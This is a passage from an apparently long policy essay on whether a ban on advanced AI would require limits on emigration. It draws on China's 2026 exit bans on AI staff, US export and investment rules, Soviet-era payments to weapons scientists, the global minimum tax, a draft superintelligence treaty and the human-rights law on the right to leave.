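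On the reported facts, Beijing needed to hold two people to recover a firm that had already left China. It would have found it hard to enforce an order against a Singapore company and its American buyer if everyone involved had been abroad. Nye and Sun argue that control over people is the foundation of China's wider system, because a state that holds the people who control a company has power over the company wherever it is registered.

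### What the published rules allow

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued two regulations in April. Order 834 concerns the security of supply chains, and Order 835 concerns foreign laws that reach into China. Both list exit bans among the measures officials can take against people who don't comply, including foreigners, and neither requires a court decision or a criminal case. These orders joined a long list. Nye and Sun report that 14 Chinese laws authorised exit bans by 2023, and that mentions of such bans in court verdicts roughly doubled each year from 2021 to 2024. (That is a count of mentions, so it shows the direction better than the number of people affected.)

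The regulations on outbound investment, in force since 1 July, cover individuals as well as companies and reinforce existing export controls, according to MERICS's *Outbound investment protections + Expanded export controls + Xi in Pyongyang*. The Australian Institute of International Affairs quotes a restriction on "dispatching technical personnel across borders". A battery firm barred from exporting a production process, for example, can't get round the ban by sending the engineers who know it to a factory in Mexico.

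The border rules of 15 September are the most important published text for researchers. Article 4, in the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), sets out three grounds for barring a citizen from leaving:

- The police have detained the person for crossing the border illegally or obtaining travel papers by fraud. The ban lasts from six months to three years.
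- The person has broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests. The ban lasts equally long, starting on the day the person returns to China.
- The person has violated rules on exporting or importing technology, in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Article 4 sets no time limit for this ban.

Officials normally have to give the person written reasons for an exit ban and explain how to appeal. Article 6 lets them stay silent if an explanation could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so an engineer might first learn of a ban at passport control.

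Commentators disagree about who the technology clause covers. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that it applies only to someone who has committed a violation. Officials can't use it against a person merely for working in AI or for a particular employer, and the rules create no general system of exit approval. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre that advises exporters on trade controls, reads the article more broadly, as a clear legal basis for stopping people who may threaten national security even if they have broken no export rule. The wording supports Song and Guan's reading, because the clause requires both a violation and a possible danger.

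Under the narrower reading, the new clause does not cover an engineer who has violated nothing, but the Exit and Entry Administration Law of 2012 still could. It lets State Council departments bar a citizen from leaving if the departure may endanger national security and interests. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, argued in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials can define security offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

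The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, wrote that the measures target people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not citizens with legitimate reasons to travel, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Most of the country's 1.4 billion people probably have nothing to fear, since so few of them handle restricted technology. The assurance is less comforting for AI engineers, because an official may be suspicious of a trip that the engineer considers legitimate. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), the official English summary, doesn't mention the technology clause.

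### From engineers to their families

On 28 September Bloomberg reported, again from unnamed sources, that the approval requirement now extended to some relatives. According to a summary of the report by InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives need Beijing's permission even for a short trip abroad, and officials plan to add more people to the list over time. Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site, adds from the same report that the measure is not a blanket ban on leaving and that it's unclear whether it covers the families of all the restricted staff.

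Article 4 doesn't mention relatives, so this requirement seems to rest on something other than the September rules. It has a precedent in the rare earths industry, which supplies metals for magnets and electronics. Asia Times (2026) describes trial measures in parts of China, where relatives of core staff have to apply well before they travel, employees in key posts have to report their children's plans to study abroad, and people who leave the industry may not work for similar companies overseas for three years.

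Requiring family members to stay behind gives a traveler a reason to return. If an executive can attend a conference in Vancouver only while a spouse and child remain in Hangzhou, staying in Canada means separation from them. In the decision rule for migration, this raises S, the value of remaining at home, without improving life there.

The October draft covers 23 AI technologies, including large language models, agents and computing clusters. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Beijing would supervise transfers of the underlying technology, such as licensing a foreign company to run a model on its own servers.

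### A competitor's controls are weak evidence about restraint

China has not given up AI, so its controls are not evidence that a society needs a closed border to do so. They show that a government may also restrict exit to win a race. The fourth step of the argument treats exit restrictions as something a society must accept in return for restraint, but a society that refused to restrain itself might end up with them too.

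China's exit controls offer some evidence about relocation. China hasn't tried to hold its whole population, or even all its programmers, but it evidently thinks a small group of specialists is worth holding, as a government worried about relocation would.

The group that needs travel approval has grown quickly, though. It used to be mainly officials, managers of state companies and scientists in sensitive fields, but the requirement reached private AI firms early in 2026 and some of their employees' children by September. Over about nine months, controls on some people spread to others, rather than from money to people as Hayek had feared.

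A society that gave up AI would also find it harder than China does to keep its specialists from leaving. An Alibaba engineer who can't leave the country still has a well-paid job at a leading AI firm, with skilled colleagues and powerful computers. If the society banned AI work and then stopped its specialists from leaving, they would lose their careers at home and the chance to resume them elsewhere. They would have more reason to escape than Chinese engineers do, and the government would have no interesting work to offer them in return for staying.

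### Do the controls keep people in or hurry them out?

Nobody can yet measure the effect. By 6 November, Timewell (2026), a Japanese consultancy, had found no detailed rules for applying the technology clause and no reported use of it. Most of the evidence is opinion about what engineers and founders will do.

A commentator who writes for Chinese readers under a pen name told Asia Times that the new rules block foreign companies' favourite method of offering Chinese engineers higher pay, residence permits and shares to help build copies of Chinese factories. Other observers thought the earlier measures had failed. They said officials could stop someone only during a criminal investigation, and staff who had retired or resigned didn't have to explain their travel plans. The Manus case suggests officials already had more power than that, since the reports mention an investment review but no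 criminal charge.

Bloomberg said the controls could backfire because ambitious specialists may feel they have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving while they still can.

A small calculation shows when that would happen. Suppose a young researcher would rather spend the next three years in Hangzhou, near family, and values those years there at $30,000 a year more than the same years abroad. For the ten years after that, working abroad would be worth $40,000 a year more. With an open border the researcher waits three years, then leaves, and gains $400,000 compared with staying for good. Leaving at once yields $310,000, because the three good years at home are lost. If q is the chance that officials will have closed the door by the third year, leaving at once is better when

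310 > 400 × (1 − q),

which is true once q exceeds 22.5 percent. Below that, the threat of an exit ban changes nothing about when the researcher leaves. Above it, the threat brings the departure forward by three years. East Germany saw something similar in the summer of 1961, when rumours about the border swelled the crowds on the trains to West Berlin.

Under these assumptions, the controls work best on senior researchers, because they are already on the list, and worst on students and junior staff, who have the most years of research ahead of them. Over a decade, losing those junior people could matter more than keeping a few top senior researchers.

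The controls may also discourage people from coming back. Xiao and Ji were living in Singapore when Beijing summoned them, and a Chinese researcher in California who reads about their case has a reason to avoid visiting home. Capital controls can similarly deter foreign investors, and the Manus order may do the same. Bloomberg's *China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) predicted that the order would chill China's AI sector, since founders and their backers can no longer count on selling to a foreign buyer.

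### What democracies restrict

The United States also limits the outflow of AI technology, mostly by controlling transactions and not travel:

| American rule | What it restricts | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound investment, since January 2025 | Investment in Chinese firms that develop certain AI systems, chips or quantum technology | People and companies, as investors |
| Support for chipmaking, since October 2022 | Helping certain Chinese plants make advanced chips | People and companies, in their work |
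| Chip exports, since October 2022 | Sending the most capable AI chips to China | Mainly companies |
| Remote computing, since November 2026 | Using such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms | Mainly companies |

The investment rule depends partly on how much computation was used to train an AI system. An American fund generally may not buy a stake in a Chinese company whose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. If the model took between 10²³ and 10²⁵, the fund usually has to notify the Treasury. The rule has exceptions, such as one for publicly traded shares, and sets lower limits for some uses. It applies to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, including a citizen who invests from an office in Singapore.

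The chipmaking rule comes closest to binding researchers, because it restricts what people may do with their skills. An American engineer needs a licence to help one of the listed kinds of Chinese plant develop or produce advanced chips, even if the engineer has lived in China for years. Within a week of the rule's announcement in 2022, the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. Washington later exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, so the rule now mainly affects those employed directly by Chinese firms. They have to get a licence, resign or give up their American status.

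Germany's original stem cell law had a similar reach. Neither law stops anyone from leaving the country, so the engineer can move to Shanghai and take almost any other job there.

Some rules also treat sharing know-how inside a country as an export. If an American company shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese employee in Texas, it may need the same licence as if it had sent them to Beijing. Japan has a comparable system.

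Taiwan goes further and restricts travel. People whose work on core technologies receives enough government funding need official approval to visit mainland China, and the requirement can continue for up to three years after they leave the job. They remain free to travel anywhere else. A democracy can therefore impose an exit restriction on engineers without closing its border. However, Taiwan faces a government that claims its territory, and few societies that give up a technology could cite so direct a threat.

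### What a country with its own ban would have to hold

Suppose one country banned the most capable AI systems and wanted nobody else to build them. Four things could leave the country: researchers, money, chips and model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

The weights are the easiest to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive or can be sent over a gigabit connection in about four and a half hours. Border guards can't stop this, so the country would have to delete the weights or secure the computers that hold them. It couldn't recall any model that its developers had already published.

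Chips are far harder to smuggle in large numbers. A rack of 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so 100,000 of them would weigh roughly 1,900 tonnes, and running them at their destination would take an enormous supply of electricity. But a country gains little by keeping its own chips from leaving if other countries can order new ones. Denmark, for example, could guard every chip on its soil and hardly delay a laboratory in Texas. Only a few places, such as the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, control enough of the supply of chips or chipmaking machines to deny them to anyone else.

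Blocking investment in foreign AI laboratories would achieve little against a rich neighbour, whose own investors could replace the missing funds.

That leaves the researchers, who carry methods in their heads that no customs officer can find. An exit ban would not stop them from working remotely for a foreign laboratory, so the government would have to forbid the work itself and find out who was doing it. Once it had such a rule and could enforce it at home, a border control would add something only for people willing to emigrate. (If AI systems come to do most AI research themselves, the departure of researchers would matter less, and the weights and chips would matter more.)

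Restrictions on chips and work, along with computer security, affect relocation most directly. For most countries, even all of these controls together would fail, because the technology already exists elsewhere. MERICS notes a report that DeepSeek had overtaken American rivals at the top of an index of business spending in the United States. An American ban would leave a working industry in China even if no American researcher moved there.

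### Would a pause push development abroad?

The best-known version of the relocation objection is the 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* by Nora Belrose, an AI researcher then at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI. Belrose assumed that any realistic pause would leave some countries out. Belrose predicted that laboratories in the pausing countries would secretly rent computers in the others, and that governments outside the pause would court AI investment while they had the chance to get ahead. Researchers would take jobs with laboratories outside the pause, often without leaving home, and the least safety-conscious would go first.

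The last prediction is about who leaves, and modest differences in behaviour would be enough to make it true. If 300 of 1,000 researchers care little about safety, and 60 percent of them and 10 percent of the others go to work for foreign laboratories, 250 people switch. The work would continue abroad with a group in which 180 people, or 72 percent, care little about safety, compared with 30 percent of the original 1,000.

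Most stem cell scientists stayed when their research was restricted, which is evidence against a large exodus. But they could move to a neighbouring field that the government still funded, and jobs abroad paid far less than leading AI laboratories do. Remote work also makes Belrose's version harder to dismiss, because researchers would not have to move.

Belrose wrote for an organised debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, where other contributors answered parts of the objection. David Manheim, in *What's in a Pause?*, agreed that nobody could coordinate or enforce an immediate pause, and argued for building an international agreement first. He thus accepted the objection to a ban by one country, but not to bans in general. Scott Alexander, reviewing the debate in *Pause For Thought*, described a more limited plan, in which the leading developers keep their lead over less careful rivals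 and use it for a short pause when that would help safety most.

How much of the lead survives depends on whether departing researchers speed up the rivals. If the leader starts L months ahead and pauses for P months while rivals advance at s times their normal speed, the remaining lead is

L − sP.

If nobody leaves and s is 1, a six-month pause cuts a nine-month lead to three months. If departures raise s to 1.25, the lead falls to a month and a half, and at 1.5 it is gone. Alexander's plan can therefore work with some relocation, but not much.

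If the ban on the technology is permanent, the rivals catch up whether or not researchers leave. This takes L/s months, which is nine months if every researcher stays and a little over seven if departures raise s to 1.25. In this example, a perfectly enforced exit ban on researchers delays the forbidden technology by less than two months. The delay would be much longer if the rivals could make no progress without the people who left, but no country was in that position in AI in 2026.

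The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the American bill that Marcus rejects, would face this problem if Congress passed it. American courts presume that a federal law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, a presumption the Supreme Court reaffirmed in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* in 2010. The reach of any ban therefore depends on its wording. A ban limited to conduct in the United States would let an American researcher move to Toronto and continue legally. A ban modelled on the chipmaking rule would still apply to that researcher in Toronto, and export provisions could deny the new laboratory American chips.

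Even the stricter version would miss many of the people it was meant to stop. A large share of the researchers in American AI laboratories came from other countries, and a rule for citizens and permanent residents would generally stop applying to a Canadian on a temporary visa who went home.

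## Alternatives to closing the border

A government that is losing people over a technology ban can make staying more attractive, pay the few specialists it can't spare, or persuade other governments to adopt the same ban. If any of these keeps the outflow tolerable, then the fourth step of the argument, that only limits on leaving can do this, is false.

### How Ireland answered mass emigration

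Hirschman compares East Germany with Ireland, which left its border open. The Irish had long called emigration a safety valve, but by the late 1950s they were comparing their country to a haemophiliac. In 1958 the government adopted a national plan to develop the economy and prevent emigration, and nobody opposed it.

The plan moved public money into investment and welcomed foreign manufacturers, who paid no tax on profits from new exports. Irish census figures show what happened to emigration:

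| Period | Average net emigration a year | Per thousand residents |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–56 | 39,400 | 13 |
| 1956–61 | 42,400 | 15 |
| 1961–66 | 16,100 | 6 |
| 1966–71 | 10,800 | 4 |
| 1971–79 | 13,600 more arrived than left | – |
| 1986–91 | 26,800 | 8 |

Hirschman accepts that Ireland's 1958 plan attracted foreign capital and industry, but calls it an open question how much it reduced emigration. Ireland had been through a bad recession in 1956 and 1957, so emigration would probably have fallen somewhat without any plan. The tax relief for exporters also dates from 1956, two years before the plan. Britain's economic trouble in the 1960s, which left fewer jobs there, is a weaker reason for doubt, because emigration fell most in the first half of the decade, when British unemployment was still around 2 percent.

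In 1973, incomes in Ireland were still less than two thirds of those in Britain, yet emigration had nearly stopped. This suggests that people need decent prospects at home more than they need incomes as high as their neighbours'. But emigration returned in the recession of the 1980s and again after 2008.

Ireland's answer also meant abandoning the policy of self-sufficiency that its governments had pursued since 1932, with high tariffs and limits on foreign ownership of factories. They dismantled it in the years after 1958. Ireland is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that only exit restrictions can stop an outflow, but it also supports the third step, that an outflow undoes the policy that caused it. A government that ended emigration by repealing its technology ban would be following Ireland's example quite closely.

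A society that wanted to keep its ban would have to find growth elsewhere, perhaps by making it easier to build houses or start firms. In the imagined country, reforms that raised incomes by 10 percent would offset six and a half years of the widening income gap with its neighbour. That delay would be useful, but few governments could produce such reforms every six years.

The country could also replace the people it lost with immigrants. Hundreds of millions of people would like to move to a richer country, and a society that fell 30 percent behind its neighbour would still look rich to most of them. Admitting nurses and builders from abroad would offset much of the depletion but do nothing about relocation. The newcomers would also not have chosen the ban, so support for it might weaken as they gained the vote.

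### Offering something the neighbour doesn't

People also stay in a country for reasons other than pay. Hirschman suggests that countries could keep their citizens by specialising in different public goods, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. One country might be known for equality, another for staying out of wars, and a third for protecting human rights. If everyone ranked countries by income alone, people would crowd into the richest. But borders could stay open without any country losing too many people if citizens who already felt some loyalty to their country came to value what it did best.

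He thought this solution was perhaps "too beautiful to be real". Good things often go together, so the richest country may also have the best universities and the most freedom. A dominant country can also spread its tastes through films and news until people elsewhere judge their own countries by its standards. Some specialities also conflict, as when a country that pursues power borders one that pursues peace.

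Ireland had in effect tried specialisation before 1958. In a 1943 broadcast, its head of government, Éamon de Valera, described an ideal Ireland of people "satisfied with frugal comfort" who gave their leisure to things of the spirit. In the 1950s, about 400,000 more people left Ireland than arrived. Similarly, Abramitzky found no sign that a stronger socialist ideology reduced departures from the kibbutzim.

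If the income gap keeps growing, even a good that people value only delays their departure. The nurse in the imagined country whose costs and attachments add up to $10,000 a year would leave in the thirteenth year. A good worth another $5,000 a year to her would keep her there until the eighteenth.

Hirschman has a second, more modest suggestion for small countries, which he calls "understood complexity". People know how to get things done at home, including whom to ask and which rules nobody follows, and this knowledge is useless elsewhere. He noticed that Colombians enjoyed explaining how odd their country was. Such familiarity probably keeps many people at home, but a government can't produce more of it when emigration rises.

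Safety from a dangerous technology could be a country's speciality if the danger stays where the technology is. Someone who fears living beside a nuclear reactor has a reason to stay in a country without any, because they would lose that safety by moving to a town with one. In the decision rule for migration, the ban then adds to S, the value of staying.

Supporters of a ban on superintelligent AI are concerned about a different danger. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) argues that such a system would threaten people everywhere, no matter where it was built. If that is true, an engineer in the imagined country faces the same risk on either side of the border, and the higher pay next door is still a reason to leave.

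The engineer's departure might make a catastrophe slightly more likely, but hardly enough to affect a selfish decision. Suppose it adds a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies. An engineer who would pay $10 to avoid that risk of death has a $10 reason to stay. But the same added risk means ten expected deaths among the ten million people in the imagined country alone. An engineer who cares about those deaths may well refuse the job, so conscience can be a reason to stay for some people who would otherwise leave. It is least likely to persuade those who think the danger is imaginary, and they are the most eager to build the technology.

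A ban on AI might still offer some benefits only to people who live in the country, such as jobs that machines haven't taken over or schools where children write their own essays. Some people would give up a lot of income for these. But a government that wants to keep its citizens this way should probably talk less about extinction and more about daily life under the ban.

### Paying weapons scientists to stay

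When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of people who could build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons lost most of their pay just as foreign travel became possible. PONARS Eurasia's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* points out that this increased both their incentive and their opportunity to sell what they knew. Western governments responded to this risk by providing money.

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which began work in Moscow in 1994. According to the Arms Control Association's *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, they wanted to keep weapons scientists at home and away from countries seeking such weapons. Scientists proposed civilian projects, and the centre paid them for the work. According to ISTC's *Fact Sheets*, it had supported more than 76,000 people and paid out $569.4 million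 in research grants by the end of 2017, or about $7,500 a person over more than two decades. The US State Department's share was $221 million for 995 projects, according to the National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013).

The American Department of Energy ran a separate programme from 1994, and by 2007 the department said it had supported 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), doubted that most of them were the people the programme was meant for. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined 97 projects with 6,453 participants and found that 54 percent had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Those participants received about $10 million of the $25 million paid out. One project initially listed 27 people but eventually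 paid 152.

Officials could do little to check scientists' backgrounds, because the Russian government would not hand over their CVs. Managers at 10 of the 22 institutes that GAO interviewed said the programme's money helped them recruit and keep younger staff. Some of those staff might otherwise have emigrated to the West. The auditors counted this as a failure because the programme was meant for Soviet-era weapons experts, but a restraining society worried about losing skilled people would count it as a success.

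Scientists who stayed at home did not always give up weapons work. A National Academies report cites a 1995 GAO review that was broadly favourable to the ISTC but noted that its grants often covered only part of a scientist's time. Most recipients still had jobs at weapons institutes and could spend the rest of their working week there. Scientists who never emigrated could also pass their know-how to foreign specialists who came to learn from them, which Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe as "brain drain through training". Russia closed one such course, for Iranian students in St Petersburg, in July 1998.

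It is hard to tell how many weapons scientists would have left without the payments. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists in 2002 and 2003, and about a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran. Those with Western grants were less likely to say so, but the grants did not go to scientists at random, and scientists who would consider such a job might not take one. Russian law also let officials refuse foreign travel for years to people who knew state secrets, so the payments were not the only possible reason scientists stayed.

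Better evidence comes from scientists who had no connection with weapons. In 1993 the financier George Soros funded grants of $500, then about a year's salary, for basic researchers in the former Soviet Union. Applicants qualified if they had published at least three articles since 1988. Ganguli (2011), in a draft of *Saving Soviet Science*, compared researchers who just met this requirement with similar ones who just missed it.

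Not everyone who qualified applied, so the share who received a grant was only 15 percentage points higher just above the line than just below it. Researchers just above the line published about 0.4 more articles each over the next four years. If the grants account for the whole difference, each grant produced between two and three extra articles (0.4 / 0.15). By a similar calculation, a grant raised a researcher's chance of still publishing between 1998 and 2002 by 40 percentage points. About 50 percent of those just below the line were still publishing then. Ganguli's published version (2017) confirms that the grants more than doubled output and kept people in science.

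The results on emigration, which come from the draft, are more mixed. Ganguli found no significant effect overall. In Moscow, where foreign embassies and the main airport made leaving easier, a grant reduced the chance of emigrating by 32 percentage points. But a further $1,000 for the research teams of top scientists seems to have helped the team leaders leave, probably because it kept them productive enough to attract foreign universities. The study identifies emigrants by the foreign addresses on their later articles, so it misses scientists who stopped publishing after they left.

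These programmes were cheap because Soviet salaries had collapsed. The specialists in the imagined country would have much better offers. Suppose foreign laboratories pay $1 million a year more than the specialists can earn at home. The government doesn't know which 200 of the 2,000 would leave, so it would have to pay all of them the difference, at a cost of $2 billion a year. That is half a percent of the country's income, which it could afford for a long time.

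A laboratory can raise its offer, though, and it needs to do so only for the people it most wants. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million. Matching that for twenty people would cost another $2 billion. The GAO's findings also suggest that if the government pays everyone who understands the banned technology, many more people will claim to understand it, and some students may learn it to get the payment.

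Paying people to stay can't prevent depletion, because too many people would need the payment. Making up the tenth-year pay gap of $7,300 for five million taxpayers would cost $36.5 billion a year, and the money could only come from those same taxpayers.

### When emigration helps the country people leave

A government may not need to stop skilled people from leaving. *Brain drain or brain gain?*, a 2025 review in Science by Catia Batista and colleagues, concludes, as Clemens does, that skilled emigration often benefits the country of origin. The main reason is that the chance of a job abroad leads people to train, and many of them stay.

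When a share m of a profession emigrates, the country still ends up with more people in that profession than before if training rises by more than m / (1 − m). If 20 percent leave, training has to rise by more than 25 percent. Training rose by far more than that in the Philippines after the United States made it easier for foreign nurses to immigrate. About nine additional people qualified as nurses for each nurse who left.

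Batista and colleagues don't assume that the chance to emigrate always leads more people to train. Philippine nursing colleges could expand quickly, and many were private businesses with a reason to do so. A country where the state limits places at medical school would lose doctors without training more. Much of the evidence also comes from poor countries, where a foreign salary can be many times the local one. The effect should be weaker in a rich society that gives up a technology, at least until the pay gap with its neighbour becomes very large.

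The effect would work against a ban that aims to stop a technology everywhere. Students in the imagined country would see what the neighbour's laboratories pay and study the mathematics they need to get in. Even if most of them stayed and took ordinary jobs, the country would be training recruits for the industry it was trying to end. Letting people leave could therefore ease depletion while making relocation worse.

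### Taking away the tax haven's advantage

If neighbouring countries adopt the same ban, people can no longer escape it by moving there. Governments have tried this with capital. In 2021 more than 130 of them agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits in every country, and the first of these governments put the rule into effect in 2024.

For example, a Danish company might book €100 million of profit in a haven that taxes it at 5 percent. Denmark's rate is 22 percent, so the company used to save €17 million. Under the agreement, Denmark collects the 10 points needed to reach the 15 percent minimum, and the saving falls to €7 million. If Denmark had stayed out, other countries where the company does business could have collected the €10 million. A haven that charges less than the minimum therefore forgoes revenue that other countries can collect. Bermuda,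 which had no corporate income tax, introduced a 15 percent tax for large multinationals in 2025.

Economists at the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that hosted the talks, estimated in 2024 that the 15 percent minimum tax would cut the amount of profit taxed below that rate by more than two thirds. But the EU Tax Observatory, a research institute in Paris, calculated in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that loopholes had roughly halved the expected revenue. One loophole lets companies pay less than 15 percent where they have real factories and staff, which gives them a reason to move factories as well as profits to low-tax countries. In January 2026 the participating governments also agreed to exempt American companies from the two rules that let other countries collect the missing tax.

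An older agreement, under which more than a hundred countries now automatically tell one another about foreigners' bank accounts, seems to have achieved more. The Observatory estimates that households evade tax on only about a quarter of their offshore wealth, whereas a decade earlier they hid most of it. Havens have survived, as Barnett says, but these agreements have made them much less useful, and neither needed a world government.

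A technology ban is harder to enforce this way than a tax. When a haven undertaxes a company, another government can collect the difference, and most of the company's tax advantage disappears. But if a country trains a forbidden AI system, no other government can offset that afterwards. An agreement to ban a technology therefore has to stop countries outside it from using the technology at all.

### A draft treaty on superintelligence

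The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, has drafted such an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that tries to bring in every other country. It estimates that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, developers in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

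The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². Anyone who owns more than 16 advanced AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in facilities that inspectors monitor. Countries outside the agreement would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. This restriction is the draft's closest equivalent to the top-up tax, because it reduces what a country can gain by staying out.

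Limits on chips would not be enough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, work that takes 16 chips today would need only one in about two and a half years, and would eventually run on an ordinary computer. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI systems more capable or much cheaper to train.

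To enforce the research ban, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They suggest that governments could pay researchers who lose their work, as well as punish those who break the rules, and cite the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) as a precedent. The ban would also cover funding, hosting and teaching the forbidden research. A company in one country could not get round it by hiring someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

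None of this requires researchers to stay in one country. The draft even protects exit for people who report violations. Governments would have to offer them asylum and safe travel, and could not punish them by restricting their movement. If the whole world enforced the ban, whether a specialist lived in Toronto or Shanghai would matter little to the coalition.

The draft's weak points are its research ban, which Scher says looks hard to verify, and its assumption that existing AI systems can't do much to advance AI research by themselves. That assumption was safer in 2025 than it is in late 2026. If it is wrong, inspectors would have to monitor what people use AI for as well as what they train.

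Enforcement could also be violent. Under the draft, a country that kept working towards superintelligence would first face sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb its data centres. A government that refused to use force against its own emigrants might therefore agree to use it against foreigners. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

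### Does a worldwide ban leave people nowhere to go?

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that free countries weakened the dictatorships of the twentieth century just by existing, because people living under those regimes could see that others lived better. A totalitarian world government could be more dangerous because it would face no such comparison and no foreign rivals. Caplan guessed that there was a 5 percent chance of one emerging within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand.

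Barnett fears a global police state because, as AI training gets cheaper, more people can do it, and a government has to watch more of them to enforce a ban.

An international ban on one activity leaves other differences between countries in place. Almost every state has joined the treaty against chemical weapons, so a chemist who wants to make nerve gas legally has practically nowhere to go. The same chemist can still leave a dictatorship for a democracy, or move to a country with better weather. Caplan's argument concerns a single government with power over everything, which is very different from a treaty between rivals such as the United States and China. An AI researcher mistreated in one country could still flee to another, but not to resume the banned work.

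This reply is convincing as long as enforcement stays narrow. Tracking 5,000 researchers, or even the 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences, would leave nearly everyone else alone. But if some research got past the ban and ordinary computers became powerful enough to use it, governments would have to either give up the ban or monitor hundreds of millions of homes. Countries might still differ in their taxes and languages, but nobody could move to escape the monitoring. Scher and colleagues want to stop the research early because they say monitoring personal computers would be morally undesirable and might not be possible.

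They also answer the charge of authoritarianism. They admit that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and centralise computers, but think the present course is worse, because whoever first controlled a superintelligence might rule everyone else. This comparison should persuade people who expect superintelligence soon. It is much less persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away, who would see the surveillance as a certain harm and the dictator as a remote possibility.

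An international agreement would reduce citizens' power to change the policy more than their freedom to leave. If Denmark bans a technology by itself, Danish voters can repeal the ban at the next election. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would start out as the only members of the governing council, so Danes who changed their minds would have to persuade both governments. Denmark could withdraw, but it would then lose its supply of AI chips, and it could face sanctions or an attack on its data centres if it tried to build what the others had banned.

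## When a limit on leaving is illiberal

The fifth step of the argument is that limits on leaving are illiberal. Liberals hold that a state needs a strong reason to interfere with how people run their lives, so a limit on leaving is illiberal if the reason is weak or if a milder measure would work. A wall easily fails that test, but the imagined country is more likely to consider a tax, a contract or a travel permit, which are harder to judge.

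### The right to leave in law

Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948, gives people the right to leave any country, including their own, and to return. The Soviet Union fiercely opposed this right and abstained in the vote, according to Utrecht University's *Article 13*.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that more than 170 states have joined, repeats the right in Article 12 and lists the exceptions. A state may restrict leaving if its law provides for the restriction and if this is necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights and freedoms of others. The restriction must also be consistent with the other rights in the Covenant. (China signed the treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it.)

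National income is not on the list of exceptions. A government that wants to stop its nurses from leaving because their departure would raise everyone else's taxes therefore has no obvious exception to rely on, although it could appeal to public health if hospitals were about to close. It could more easily appeal to national security or the rights of others if it feared that work on the technology would move abroad.

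*General Comment No. 27* (1999) explains how the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, applies these exceptions. A restriction must be able to achieve its purpose, be the least intrusive measure that would work, and be proportionate to the interest it protects. The law must set precise criteria, and officials must give reasons. A state also may not turn the exception into the rule.

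The committee also says that a state may not stop people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets. It criticises governments that ask for an employer's supporting statement, charge far more for a passport than it costs to issue, or place restrictions on relatives travelling together. In 1992 it told Belarus that a draft law on exit visas, particularly for people who held state secrets, was incompatible with Article 12, according to a compilation of its findings titled *Movement*.

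Democracies routinely restrict exit. Courts take the passports of people awaiting trial, and the United States refuses passports to parents who owe more than $2,500 in child support. These measures apply to named people for reasons that a judge can check, and hardly anyone thinks them illiberal. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati (2012), writing about poor countries that lose their graduates, concluded that emigration restrictions today would violate a human right set out in treaties, but these measures show that his conclusion is too simple.

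### Why leaving matters to strict communities

Some liberals think that people may live under almost any rules as long as they can leave. Robert Nozick defended a version of this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that because people differ too much for any one community to suit them all, a just society would be a framework of many communities among which people choose. Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) calls this framework a "meta-utopia". A community inside it could ban computers or private property, because nobody has to live there.

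The political theorist Chandran Kukathas reaches a similar conclusion from freedom of association. If people may associate as they wish, they may also stop associating, and no authority may force them to remain. *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’* (Fagan, 2006) reports that Kukathas calls leaving an "inalienable right" and the individual's "only fundamental right". In his view, a community need not value freedom in any other respect, but its members keep this right even if the community does not recognise it.

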